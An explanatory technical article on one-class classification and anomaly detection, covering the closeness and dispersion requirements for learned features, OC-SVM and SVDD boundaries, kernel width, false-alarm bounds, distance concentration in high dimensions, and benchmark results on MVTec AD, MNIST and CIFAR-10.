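# Learned features for one-class classification: the closeness and dispersion requirements

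## One-class classification and its two requirements

One-class classification is the task of deciding whether a new input belongs to a class when all the training examples come from that class. Researchers call this class normal in the sense of "as it should be", which is unrelated to the normal distribution. They call any input from outside the class abnormal or, depending on the application, anomalous, novel or out-of-distribution. Engineers use one-class classifiers to monitor machinery such as helicopter gearboxes and to find faulty products on a production line.

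Inspecting cables by camera is a typical one-class classification task. *PB-IAD* (2025) counts 224 training images of good cables in MVTec AD, a public collection of industrial photographs. The test set has 58 more images of good cables and 92 of defective ones, with eight kinds of defect, including a cut in the outer insulation. The classifier has to accept the 58 and reject the 92 after training only on images of good cables.

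Abnormal examples are usually missing because a well-run production line produces few of them. Those few are often unlabelled, and Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, add that anomalies can be so diverse that a complete model of them is hard to learn. MVTec AD covers 73 types of defect in 15 categories, according to *Multi-AD* (2026), but a factory can always produce new types. In other applications, abnormal examples exist but are hard to collect. Perera and Patel (2018), in *Learning Deep Features for One-Class Classification*, give the example of phones that continuously check whether the enrolled user is holding them, where privacy concerns make it difficult to collect data from other people.

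A developer with a few hundred cut cables could train an ordinary two-class classifier, which only needs a boundary somewhere between good cables and cut ones. That boundary would be of little use for a cable with a missing wire, which could fall on either side. A one-class classifier needs a boundary that encloses the normal examples on all sides. The hope, as Perera, Oza and Patel (2021) put it in *One-Class Classification*, is that this boundary also separates them from everything else in the world. Two standard tools draw such boundaries. The one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM) separates the normal examples from the origin with a hyperplane, and support vector data description (SVDD) encloses them in the smallest possible sphere. Both take vectors of numbers as input, and their success depends heavily on which vectors they get.

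A neural-network feature extractor is the part of a network that turns an input, such as an image, into a vector. These vectors are the features of the input, and the space that contains them is the feature space. In AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, Perera and Patel treat the convolution layers as the extractor and the layers after them as the classifier. Training adjusts the extractor's weights, so a different training objective gives different features.

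An autoencoder is a network with an encoder that compresses the input into a short vector and a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from that vector. Training minimises the difference between the input and its reconstruction, so it requires no labels. Because the vector is short, it has to keep the information that matters most for reconstruction. Developers either use the vector as features or treat a high reconstruction error as a sign of abnormality, though Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* that autoencoders can reconstruct abnormal inputs too accurately for the error to identify them.

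Whatever features it uses, the detector computes an anomaly score, which is higher for inputs that look less normal. A common score is the distance between an input's features and the centre of the normal features. The detector rejects the input when its score passes a threshold.

### Closeness and dispersion

Schlachter, Liao and Yang (2018), in *One-Class Feature Learning Using Intra-Class Splitting*, give two conditions a feature space must meet for a one-class classifier to draw a tight boundary in it. Closeness requires the features of normal examples to lie near one another, and dispersion requires the features of abnormal inputs to lie far from them. Raw high-dimensional data such as natural images typically meet neither condition, so one-class classification depends heavily on the feature extractor.

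Schlachter and colleagues compare the closeness and dispersion requirements to linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method that looks for a projection in which each group of points is tight and the groups are far apart. The aims are similar, but linear discriminant analysis needs labelled examples of every group, and in one-class classification one of the two groups is missing from the training data.

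Perera and Patel had already proposed a similar pair of requirements, compactness and descriptiveness. Compactness is the same as closeness and requires different images of the same class to have similar features. Descriptiveness differs slightly from dispersion because it requires images of any two different classes to have distinct features. A feature space that mixes all kinds of abnormal input together, far from the normal class, could satisfy dispersion without being descriptive. This mixing would not make one-class classification worse.

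Neither property is much use without the other. Perera and Patel show this with photographs of chairs, treating ordinary chairs as the normal class and odd-looking ones as abnormal. When they trained AlexNet further on the normal chairs only, every training image had the same label, so the network could reach zero error by setting all its weights to zero. Normal and abnormal chairs ended up at the same point, so the features were perfectly compact but could not distinguish the two.

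### The same five cables under three feature maps

Suppose a simplified inspection system takes two measurements of each cable, in millimetres. The first, *u*, is the cable's position in the picture, which does not indicate damage. The second, *v*, is the length of bare wire showing, which should be zero. Three good cables measure (0, 0), (8, 0) and (16, 0), and two damaged ones measure (4, 3) and (12, 3). The table compares three ways of turning these measurements into features.

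| | Map A: (*u*/16, 0) | Map B: (*u*, *v*) | Map C: (*u*/16, *v*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of good cables | (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 0), (8, 0), (16, 0) | (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (1, 0) |
| Features of damaged cables | (0.25, 0), (0.75, 0) | (4, 3), (12, 3) | (0.25, 3), (0.75, 3) |
| Largest distance between two good cables | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| Smallest distance from a damaged cable to a good one | 0.25 | 5 | 3.01 |
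| Good cables: distance from their centre | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 8, 0, 8 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Damaged cables: distance from that centre | 0.25, 0.25 | 5, 5 | 3.01, 3.01 |

Map A meets only closeness. It packs the good cables into a short segment and drops the damaged ones in between them.

Map B meets only the dispersion requirement. Each damaged cable is 5 away from the nearest good one, but the good cables are so spread out that the smallest circle around them has radius 8, and both damaged cables fall inside it. Scoring by distance to the nearest good cable also fails, because each good cable is 8 from the nearest other good cable, which is farther than the damaged cables are.

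Map C meets both requirements, and any threshold between 0.5 and 3.01 sorts the five cables correctly. The damaged cables are nearer to the good ones under map C than under map B, so the distance to abnormal inputs is not very informative unless it is compared with the spread of the normal features. Real data can resemble map B. Ruff and colleagues note that in biomedical datasets the variation from one person to the next is often at least as large as the distance to the patients one wants to find.

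Since *v* is zero for all the good cables, maps A and C send every good cable to exactly the same point. No calculation on the training data can therefore show which map works. A developer who picks C does so because they know from outside the data that bare wire matters.

Developers can measure closeness on the examples they have, by averaging the distances between pairs of normal features and repeating the calculation on normal images held back from training. Dispersion is harder to measure because it concerns inputs that nobody has seen yet. Ruff and colleagues state the usual assumption that most normal data lie in a small, bounded region, whereas the set of anomalies "need not be concentrated and can be unbounded". A developer who obtains some abnormal images can measure dispersion for those, but can't be certain that the result holds for other kinds. Perera and Patel say that training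 data from a single class cannot show whether features are descriptive, so they add a labelled dataset of other objects. Schlachter and colleagues use the least typical normal examples in place of abnormal ones. Both methods need information beyond the closeness of the normal class, and that information comes with an assumption about what abnormal inputs are like.

### What "dispersion" means when there are several normal classes

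Related work trains detectors on several labelled normal classes at once, and there "dispersion" usually means distance between the known classes. In *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) train with a compactness loss, which pulls each example towards a prototype of its own class, and a dispersion loss, which pushes the prototypes apart. They reason that unfamiliar inputs tend to land between the known classes, as a fox would between cats and dogs, so a wider gap makes them easier to detect. Feng, Jin and Wang, in *CASE*, call the same two properties intra-class compactness and inter-class separability. Spreading the known classes apart seems to help on average. With the 100 classes of small photographs in CIFAR-100 as normal, and thresholds that accept 95% of normal images, Ming and colleagues cut the share of unfamiliar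 images wrongly accepted to 46.9%, from 60.2% for the most recent rival method. On photographs of places, however, the share fell only from 80.7% to 79.6%. Distance between known classes can therefore help achieve dispersion in the one-class sense but does not guarantee it, and *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists separation from abnormal inputs as a further measure. The multi-class dispersion loss is undefined when there is only one normal class, because it averages over the other known classes.

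### The one-versus-rest test and its two scores

Researchers mostly compare one-class classifiers with a one-versus-rest test on a labelled dataset. They treat one class as normal, train only on that class, and test on images from all the classes, then repeat the process with each of the other classes as normal. Most of these tests use one of three datasets, each with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing and shoes), and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). In *Deep One-Class Classification Using Intra-Class Splitting*, Schlachter, Liao and Yang (2019) used 5,000 to roughly 6,000 normal training images per task and a test set of 1,000 normal and 9,000 abnormal images.

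That imbalance makes plain accuracy misleading, since a detector that rejects everything is right nine times out of ten. Balanced accuracy corrects for it. With abnormal images counted as positives, it is

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{abnormal images rejected}}{\text{all abnormal images}} + \frac{\text{normal images accepted}}{\text{all normal images}}\right)$$

and the detector that rejects everything gets 50%. In their 2018 experiments Schlachter and colleagues fed raw pixels to an OC-SVM and measured 84.2% on MNIST, 82.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 56.5% on CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten choices of normal class. Features that they had trained for closeness and dispersion raised these to 91.3%, 87.7% and 60.6%. These numbers probably flatter all the methods somewhat, because the researchers chose the threshold on a random fifth of the test set, abnormal images included,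 and nobody running a real one-class system has that.

The second score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The two damaged and three good cables form six pairs of one damaged and one good cable. With distance from the centre as the anomaly score, map C orders all six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 100%. Maps A and B each order two correctly, for an AUROC of 33%.

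AUROC can fall below chance on real images too. The table shows some of the values, in percent, that Schlachter and colleagues reported in 2019 for an OC-SVM without learned features and for Deep SVDD, a neural network trained to map normal examples close to a fixed centre.

| Normal class | Dataset | OC-SVM | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | MNIST | 99.2 | 99.7 |
| Digit 5 | MNIST | 77.4 | 88.5 |
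| Ankle boot | Fashion-MNIST | 97.8 | 93.2 |
| Shirt | Fashion-MNIST | 78.6 | 74.9 |
| Cat | CIFAR-10 | 49.4 | 59.1 |
| Automobile | CIFAR-10 | 38.5 | 65.9 |

With automobiles as the normal class, the OC-SVM tended to rate other objects as more normal than automobiles. Flipping the sign of the score would give 61.5%, but the right sign depends on which class is abnormal, which the developer does not know. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Testing the Test*, using the reverse set-up, in which nine classes are normal and one is abnormal. On CIFAR-10 pixels, 43% of their results fell below chance, averaged over three simple detectors, while others were well above it. On Fashion-MNIST pixels, where the classes overlap less, only 3% fell below chance.

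Scores on CIFAR-10 have since risen considerably, though how much depends on where the features come from. Yamaç and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 71.7% for an autoencoder trained from scratch on each normal class, against 64.8% for Deep SVDD, but they selected their models on a validation set that contained abnormal images. Park, Seo and Kim (2025), in *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks*, start from a network pretrained on a large collection of other images and reach 99.3% on CIFAR-10, 94.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 99.8% on MVTec AD.

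A high score on one of these benchmarks does not imply a high score on the others. In the one-versus-rest test, an abnormal image shows a different kind of object, while in the cable case it shows the same object with a small fault. In the comparison by Park and colleagues, PatchCore, an inspection method that works on small image patches, scores 99.2% on MVTec AD but 64.1% on CIFAR-10. Its features place scratches and cuts far from sound products, but many dogs and trucks are hard to distinguish from the normal class.

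## How one-class classifiers draw a boundary

A feature extractor only supplies vectors, and a separate rule, fitted to the vectors of the normal examples, decides which new vectors to accept. Common rules include the OC-SVM, SVDD, kernel density estimation and the distance to the nearest neighbour. All of them use distances between a new vector and the normal ones, so they depend on closeness and dispersion.

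### The hyperplane and the sphere

Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, looked for a small region that a new normal example would miss with a probability chosen in advance. They argued that this is easier than estimating the whole probability density of the normal class, and that a detector doesn't need the density anyway. Their method, the OC-SVM, solves

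$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\ \frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\varphi(x_i)\rangle\ge\rho-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

- $x_i$ is the feature vector of the *i*-th of *n* normal training examples.
- $\varphi$ is a further mapping, which comes with the kernel (explained below).
- $w$ is the vector perpendicular to the hyperplane, and $\rho$ is the offset. The hyperplane lies at a distance $\rho/\|w\|$ from the origin, and minimising the first two terms pushes it as far out as the data allow.
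- $\xi_i$ is the slack of example *i*, the amount by which it falls short of the hyperplane. It is zero for examples on the correct side.
- $\nu$ (the Greek letter nu) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the price of slack.

The detector accepts a new input *x* if $\langle w,\varphi(x)\rangle\ge\rho$.

Nobody has to compute $\varphi$, because the solution needs only inner products between mapped points, and a kernel function gives those directly. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\gamma\|x-y\|^2)$, which is a similarity: 1 for identical vectors, and close to 0 for distant ones. A larger $\gamma$ makes the similarity fall off faster, which people call a narrower kernel. With a kernel, the acceptance rule becomes

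$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)\ge\rho,$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. An input far from all the normal examples has a similarity of almost zero to each of them, so its score is almost zero, and the origin's score is exactly zero. This is why it makes sense to separate the normal examples from the origin, which otherwise looks like an arbitrary point.

Without a kernel, the choice of origin can matter a lot. One good cable in the earlier example has the features (0, 0) under all three maps, and no hyperplane can separate the origin from a set that contains it. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a Gaussian kernel removes this problem for any dataset. The similarity between any two points is positive, so the mapped points lie in one orthant (the many-dimensional version of a quadrant), and each has length 1.

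SVDD uses a sphere with centre *c* and radius *R*. In the notation of Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, who went on to replace $\varphi$ with a trained network in Deep SVDD, the problem is

$$\min_{R,c,\xi}\ R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\varphi(x_i)-c\|^2\le R^2+\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

The slack $\xi_i$ now measures how much example *i*'s squared distance from the center exceeds the squared radius. Unlike a hyperplane, a sphere bounds the normal region on every side.

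With a Gaussian kernel the two methods give the same detector. Every mapped point has length 1, since $k(x,x)=\exp(0)=1$, so

$$\|\varphi(x)-c\|^2=1+\|c\|^2-2\langle c,\varphi(x)\rangle.$$

A point is therefore inside the sphere exactly when its inner product with *c* is large enough, which is the hyperplane rule with *w* pointing in the direction of *c*. Geometrically, all the data lie on the surface of a ball of radius 1, and a sphere and a hyperplane both slice a cap off that surface. The optimisation picks the same cap too. Solving for SVDD's weights means maximising

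$$\sum_i\alpha_i k(x_i,x_i)-\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j),$$

and the first sum always equals 1. What remains is to minimise the double sum, and the OC-SVM minimises the same double sum under the same constraints.

### What ν controls

The weights satisfy $0\le\alpha_i\le 1/(\nu n)$ and $\sum_i\alpha_i=1$. Only the training examples with non-zero weights, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Every training example outside the boundary has the maximum weight, $1/(\nu n)$.

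Because the weights sum to one, at most $\nu n$ examples can have the maximum weight, so $\nu$ is an upper bound on the share of training examples left outside the boundary. At least $\nu n$ examples must have nonzero weight, so $\nu$ is a lower bound on the share of support vectors. For the 224 training images of good cables in MVTec AD and $\nu=0.05$, $\nu n$ is 11.2, so the boundary leaves out at most 11 images and has at least 12 support vectors. Schölkopf and colleagues also proved that both shares converge to $\nu$ as the training set grows, if the data come from a continuous distribution and the kernel is analytic and not constant.

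This makes $\nu$ useful when the training set contains a few anomalies. Schölkopf and colleagues ran their method with $\nu=0.05$ on 2,007 images of handwritten digits, adding each digit's label to its pixels as ten extra numbers. The 20 worst outliers were mostly odd-looking or mislabeled digits.

The share of training examples that become support vectors also gives a rough estimate of the share of new normal examples the detector will reject. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, trained SVDD on 400 handwritten threes, and 11% of them became support vectors. The detector then rejected 24 of 200 new threes, or 12%.

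### Density and nearest neighbours

Kernel density estimation (also called the Parzen window method) places a small bump on every normal example and adds up the bumps. Up to a constant factor, the estimated density at *x* is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x_i,x),$$

and the anomaly score is $-\log\hat p(x)$. The OC-SVM turns into this method when $\nu$ reaches 1, because the constraints then force every weight to be exactly $1/n$. At smaller values of $\nu$, the OC-SVM can drop the examples deep inside the normal region and keep only those near its edge, which makes scoring cheaper. Training is a different matter: kernel methods compare all pairs of training examples, so their cost grows at least with the square of *n* unless one approximates.

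Nearest-neighbour scoring needs no training at all. The anomaly score is

$$s(x)=\min_i\|x-x_i\|,$$

or the average distance to the few nearest normal examples, which is less sensitive to a single odd one. There is no kernel width to set, but somebody still has to choose how many neighbours to use.

### What goes wrong when a requirement is missing

With a Gaussian kernel and $\gamma=1$, a new normal input at a squared distance of 1 from its nearest normal training example has a similarity to it of $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$. An abnormal input at a squared distance of 4 has a similarity of $e^{-4}\approx 0.018$, about 20 times smaller, so a threshold can easily separate the two. If the abnormal input is at a squared distance of 1.1 instead, its similarity is 0.33, and ordinary variation among normal inputs is enough to mix the two groups up. A narrower kernel doesn't solve this. With $\gamma=10$,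 the ratio between the similarities grows from 1.1 to 2.7, but the similarities themselves fall to about 0.00005 and 0.00002, so normal inputs are almost as dissimilar to one another as to anything else.

The cable example shows how each rule behaves. Map B kept the good cables far apart, at (0, 0), (8, 0) and (16, 0). Suppose it places a new good cable at (4, 0), halfway between two training cables, and a damaged one, with 3 mm of bare wire, at (8, 3).

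- Nearest neighbour: the good cable is 4 from its nearest training example and the damaged one is 3, so any threshold that accepts the good cable accepts the damaged one.
- Density estimation with $\gamma=1$: the good cable scores 0.00000008 and the damaged one 0.00004, so the damaged cable looks about 550 times more normal.
- OC-SVM with $\gamma=1$: the training cables have practically no similarity to one another, so all three get the same weight and the scores match those of density estimation.
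- SVDD without a kernel: the circle needs a radius of 8, and the damaged cable is 3 from its centre.

All four boundaries have to be loose enough to accept normal inputs that are not in the training set, so they also accept the damaged cable.

Map A lacks dispersion. It places the damaged cables between the good ones, so SVDD without a kernel and nearest-neighbour scoring both rate them as more normal than most of the good cables. The OC-SVM with $\gamma=1$ accepts the damaged cables, scoring them 0.75 against a threshold of 0.68. Density estimation gives them 0.82 but gives two of the three good cables only 0.72. Tightening the boundary would not help, because a new good cable at position 4 would have the features (0.25, 0), the same as a damaged cable, and no rule can separate identical vectors.

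### The kernel width

Map B's features record the damage, but whether the OC-SVM detects it depends on $\gamma$. The table gives the threshold and the scores of the two new cables when $\nu$ is small enough to keep all three training cables inside the boundary.

| $\gamma$ | Threshold $\rho$ | New good cable (4, 0) | Damaged cable (8, 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.00000008 | 0.00004 | Rejects both |
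| 0.01 | 0.538 | 0.552 | 0.492 | Accepts only the good cable |
| 0.001 | 0.887 | 0.925 | 0.930 | Accepts both |

The same thing happens on real data. According to *The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description* (2018), a kernel that is too narrow makes SVDD overestimate the number of anomalies, and one that is too wide makes it miss many of them. With a very narrow kernel, SVDD comes close to density estimation, and almost every training example becomes a support vector. With a very wide kernel, the boundary returns to the plain sphere.

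In two-class classification, a developer would try several widths and keep the one with the fewest errors on held-back examples of both classes. *Model Selection for Anomaly Detection* (2017) explains that this kind of cross-validation is unavailable here because one class is missing. Held-back good cables can still rule out $\gamma=1$, which rejects the new good cable. But they can't show whether 0.01 or 0.001 is better, since both accept every good cable and only a damaged cable would reveal the difference.

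Some rules pick a width from the normal data alone. *The Trace Criterion* does this using a compressed version of the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples. Such a rule can find the scale on which the normal data vary. I would be cautious about concluding more from the chosen width, because the rule doesn't use any information about how far away the abnormal inputs are.

### Assuming that abnormal inputs are spread evenly

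Choosing between the two remaining widths requires an assumption about abnormal inputs. Tax and Duin assume that these inputs are spread uniformly in and around the normal class. The chance of accepting an abnormal input is then the share of the surrounding volume that the boundary encloses, which a developer can measure without any abnormal examples. Under this assumption, minimizing the number of missed abnormal inputs means minimizing the enclosed volume. For the cables, this favours $\gamma=0.01$ over 0.001 because the boundary is tighter.

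Their procedure starts with the smallest plain sphere around the normal examples and draws random points uniformly inside it. For each candidate pair of $\gamma$ and $\nu$, they fit SVDD and compute

$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{support vectors}}{n}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{random points accepted}}{\text{random points drawn}}.$$

The first term estimates how many normal inputs the detector will reject, and the second estimates how many abnormal inputs it will accept. The chosen pair of settings is the one with the lowest $\Lambda$. The random points are used only to choose these settings, so SVDD still trains on normal examples alone.

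Tax and Duin tested one-class classifiers on photographs that contain two textures, treating one as normal and the other as abnormal. They trained on 400 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. To describe each patch with fewer than 256 pixel values, they used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. With 12 directions, the classifier for the first photograph rejected 6.5% of the normal texture and accepted 15.6% of the abnormal one. With 160 directions, it accepted 41.9% of the abnormal texture.

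In 160 directions, random points almost never land near the normal data. Lengthening a cube's edges by 10% multiplies its volume by 2.6 in 10 dimensions, but by about 4 million in 160. Practically none of the 100,000 random points fell inside any boundary, so a loose boundary scored no worse than a tight one. Drawing the points from a box instead of a sphere caused the same problem with only 12 directions, and the detector accepted 50.7% of the abnormal texture.

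The third photograph is more worrying because the results on random points did not reveal the problem. The detector accepted only 9.9% of the random points and rejected only 8.3% of the normal texture, but it accepted 98.9% of the real abnormal texture. The abnormal texture consisted of shorter versions of the straws in the normal one, and its features formed a tight cluster inside the normal region, much like those of the damaged cables under map A.

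The assumption also depends on the features. Inputs spread evenly in pixel space will generally not be spread evenly after a neural network has mapped them, and the network may well map them to the same region as the normal class. A small volume is therefore good evidence of few missed anomalies only when the feature space already has dispersion.

### Bounds on false alarms

A false alarm is a normal input that the detector rejects. Schölkopf and colleagues proved a bound on how often this happens when the region is slightly enlarged, assuming that the training examples and the new normal inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. With high probability, the chance that a new normal input falls outside the enlarged region is below a quantity that shrinks as *n* grows and rises with the total slack. Because the bound applies to the enlarged region, they recommend multiplying the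 threshold $\rho$ by a number below 1 in practice.

Suk and Kpotufe (2025), in *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees*, summarise the later journal version of the bound as growing like

$$\frac{\nu}{r}+\frac{1}{r^2 n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here *r* is the largest distance from the origin at which a hyperplane can still have all the normal data on its far side. Closeness enters through *r*, which is at least as large as the smallest similarity between two normal examples. If no two normal examples are more than a squared distance of 1 apart and $\gamma=1$, then *r* is at least 0.37 and the second term is at most 7.4/*n*. If squared distances go up to 4, the guarantee on *r* drops to 0.018 and the second term can reach about 2,980/*n*, which is worthless for 224 cables. *A Powerful Chi-Square Specification Test with Support Vectors*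 (2025) relies on the same relation, a smaller error bound for a hyperplane farther from the origin, to analyse a statistical test.

Suk and Kpotufe's own method, SONAR, is an online variant of the OC-SVM for streams such as the network traffic of smart devices. It approximates the Gaussian kernel with a finite list of sines and cosines, so it can update the hyperplane after each example without storing the example. Adding $\rho^2/2$ to the objective makes the updates converge quickly. Suk and Kpotufe prove that the exact solution has a false-alarm rate below $\nu$, without the division by *r*. SONAR's solution after *n* examples satisfies the same limit if one lowers the threshold by a fraction $\varepsilon$ and $n/\log n$ is at least of the order of $1/(\varepsilon\nu)^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\nu=0.05$ that is 40,000, so *n* has to be around half a million, ignoring an unspecified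 constant and a factor for the confidence level. That many normal examples are available from network traffic but not from a cable factory with a few hundred photographs.

None of these bounds limits the number of abnormal inputs that the detector misses. For example, maps A and C, which are identical on good cables, get the same bound, although only map C separates the damaged ones. Suk and Kpotufe show that SONAR's hyperplane is at least *r* from the origin. A larger distance tends to mean a smaller accepted region, which helps the detector reject abnormal inputs near the boundary, but they leave direct bounds on misses to future work.

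Lowering the threshold to secure the false-alarm guarantee can make the detector miss more anomalies. Under map B with $\gamma=0.01$, the OC-SVM correctly rejected the damaged cable, which scored 0.492 against a threshold of 0.538. Lowering the threshold by 10%, to 0.485, makes the detector accept the cable.

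## Checking whether images meet the requirements before training

Before training a feature extractor, a developer can check whether raw pixels are good enough by using them as input to an OC-SVM or a nearest-neighbour rule. A CIFAR-10 colour image, for example, becomes a vector of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Results on photographs are usually poor for two reasons. A fault that changes only a few of the numbers is hard to detect among the ordinary variation in the others, and pixel distance depends more on background, colour, position and lighting than on the kind of object in the picture. Reducing the number of dimensions can help with the first problem but does not fix the second.

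### How extra dimensions hide a fault

Suppose a normal input has *d* features, each an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For two normal inputs *x* and *y*, the squared distance is

$$\|x-y\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-y_i)^2.$$

Each difference $x_i-y_i$ has variance 2, so each squared difference has mean 2 and variance 8. The sum has mean $2d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8d}$, and its relative spread is

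$$\frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2d}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}.$$

If normal inputs have *d* independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two inputs is 100% of the mean for *d* = 2 and 2.6% for *d* = 3,072. With 3,072 such features, all normal inputs are about equally far apart. The farthest of 5,000 training examples would be less than 10% farther from a new input than the nearest one.

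Researchers call this effect distance concentration. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved a general version in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* If the variance of the distance, divided by the square of its mean, goes to zero as dimensions are added, the ratio of the farthest to the nearest distance goes to 1. The features don't have to be independent, and the result still holds in one of their examples where every feature depends on the one before it. In their simulations, the difference between near and far neighbours could blur with as few as 15 dimensions.

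Concentration alone does not hide abnormal inputs, though. Take the squared distance from the centre as the anomaly score, and create an abnormal input by adding five standard deviations to one feature of a normal one. Normal inputs have a mean score of *d* with variance $2d$, and abnormal ones a mean of $d+25$ with variance $2d+100$. If both scores are roughly Gaussian, then

$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{25}{\sqrt{4d+100}}\right),$$

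where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The table compares this with a different kind of abnormal input, which deviates by only half a standard deviation but does so in every feature.

| Abnormal input | AUROC, *d* = 10 | AUROC, *d* = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature shifted by 5 standard deviations | 98% | 59% |
| Every feature shifted by 0.5 standard deviations | 64% | almost 100% |

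Extra dimensions help when they carry information about the abnormality and hurt otherwise. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel reach the same conclusion in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2012). They find that a large share of irrelevant features can mask the relevant distances, and that this is a bigger problem than distance concentration. *Theory of high-dimensional outliers* (2019) derives a similar distinction between outliers that deviate in many directions and those that deviate in few.

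A detector that looked only at the shifted feature would have an AUROC above 99.9% at any *d*, but the developer doesn't know which feature that will be. Flagging any input with an extreme feature partly solves this, but normal inputs often have extreme features too when *d* is large. Zimek and colleagues calculate that the probability of a normal input having all its features within three standard deviations of the mean is 97% for 10 features, 76% for 100 and under 7% for 1,000. With 3,072 features, the most extreme one in a normal input is typically about 3.7 standard deviations out, so a shift of five would usually stand out but a shift of three would not.

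Thresholds also become harder to set. Zimek and colleagues point out that a score can rank inputs well even when its values are nearly identical. In the example with 3,072 features, normal inputs have a mean score of 3,072 and a standard deviation of 78. Raising the threshold from the mean to only 5% above it reduces the share of normal inputs rejected from about half to about 2.5%.

### What pixel distance measures

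Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so the independence assumed in this calculation is far from true of images, which lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the pixel space. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) describes the low intrinsic dimension of many practical datasets as a "saving grace", and notes that nearest-neighbour classifiers still work reasonably well on high-dimensional data. Beyer and colleagues give the extreme case, in which all the features of a point are equal. The data then lie on a diagonal line, and adding dimensions does not make the distances concentrate.

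*Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (Peng, Gui and Wu, 2024) separates distance concentration from the manifold effect. In its analysis, added dimensions bring more redundant features, and the variance ends up in a few principal components.

For correlated Gaussian features, the formula for the relative spread still holds if one replaces *d* by an effective dimension,

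$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the *j*-th principal component. Suppose ten components of a 3,072-dimensional dataset carry 90% of the variance in equal parts, and the other 3,062 share the remaining 10%. The effective dimension is about 12 and the relative spread is 40%, so distances no longer concentrate.

Whether the detector finds an abnormal input now depends on the direction of the deviation. A shift of five standard deviations along one of the ten large components gives an AUROC of about 98%, as in the ten-dimensional case. The same shift along one of the small components gives 50%, which is chance, because it changes the squared distance by far less than the ordinary variation along the large components does. Dividing each component by its standard deviation would make all 3,072 dimensions equally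 important again and return the AUROC to 59%.

In photographs, the large components tend to be things like overall brightness and background colour. For example, with pixel values between 0 and 1, brightening a 32 × 32 colour image by 0.05 everywhere moves it by a squared distance of 3,072 × 0.05² = 7.7. A fault that covers 5 × 5 pixels and changes each of their 75 colour values by 0.3 moves it by 75 × 0.3² = 6.8. The change in lighting moves the image farther, even though it would be hardly noticeable and the fault would be plainly visible. Moving a cable sideways by a few pixels can have an even larger effect, since it changes all the values along the cable's edges.

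### What shallow detectors score on pixels

In their Deep SVDD paper, Ruff and colleagues ran three detectors without learned features on the one-versus-rest test: an OC-SVM, kernel density estimation, and an isolation forest, which scores an input by how few random splits of the data isolate it. They normalised each image's contrast and kept enough principal components to preserve 95% of the variance. They chose the OC-SVM's kernel width using a tenth of the test set, including abnormal images, which gave the OC-SVM a small advantage. The table shows AUROC in percent for some of the classes and the averages over all ten.

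| Normal class | OC-SVM | Kernel density estimation | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 97.3 |
| Digit 5 | 77.1 | 73.8 | 85.5 |
| **MNIST average** | 91.3 | 86.9 | 92.3 |
| Truck | 75.9 | 76.0 | 58.9 |
| Frog | 74.7 | 74.9 | 42.9 |
| Cat | 55.9 | 56.4 | 55.1 |
| Bird | 50.0 | 50.1 | 49.2 |
| **CIFAR-10 average** | 64.8 | 64.9 | 55.5 |

The OC-SVM scores above 88% on eight of the ten MNIST digits. These digits are centered on a plain background, so two images differ mostly in their strokes. CIFAR-10 photographs have varied backgrounds, and the OC-SVM's average score drops to 64.8%. The scores also depend on preprocessing and tuning. With automobiles as the normal class, the OC-SVM scores 63.8% here, compared with 38.5% in the 2019 comparison by Schlachter and colleagues.

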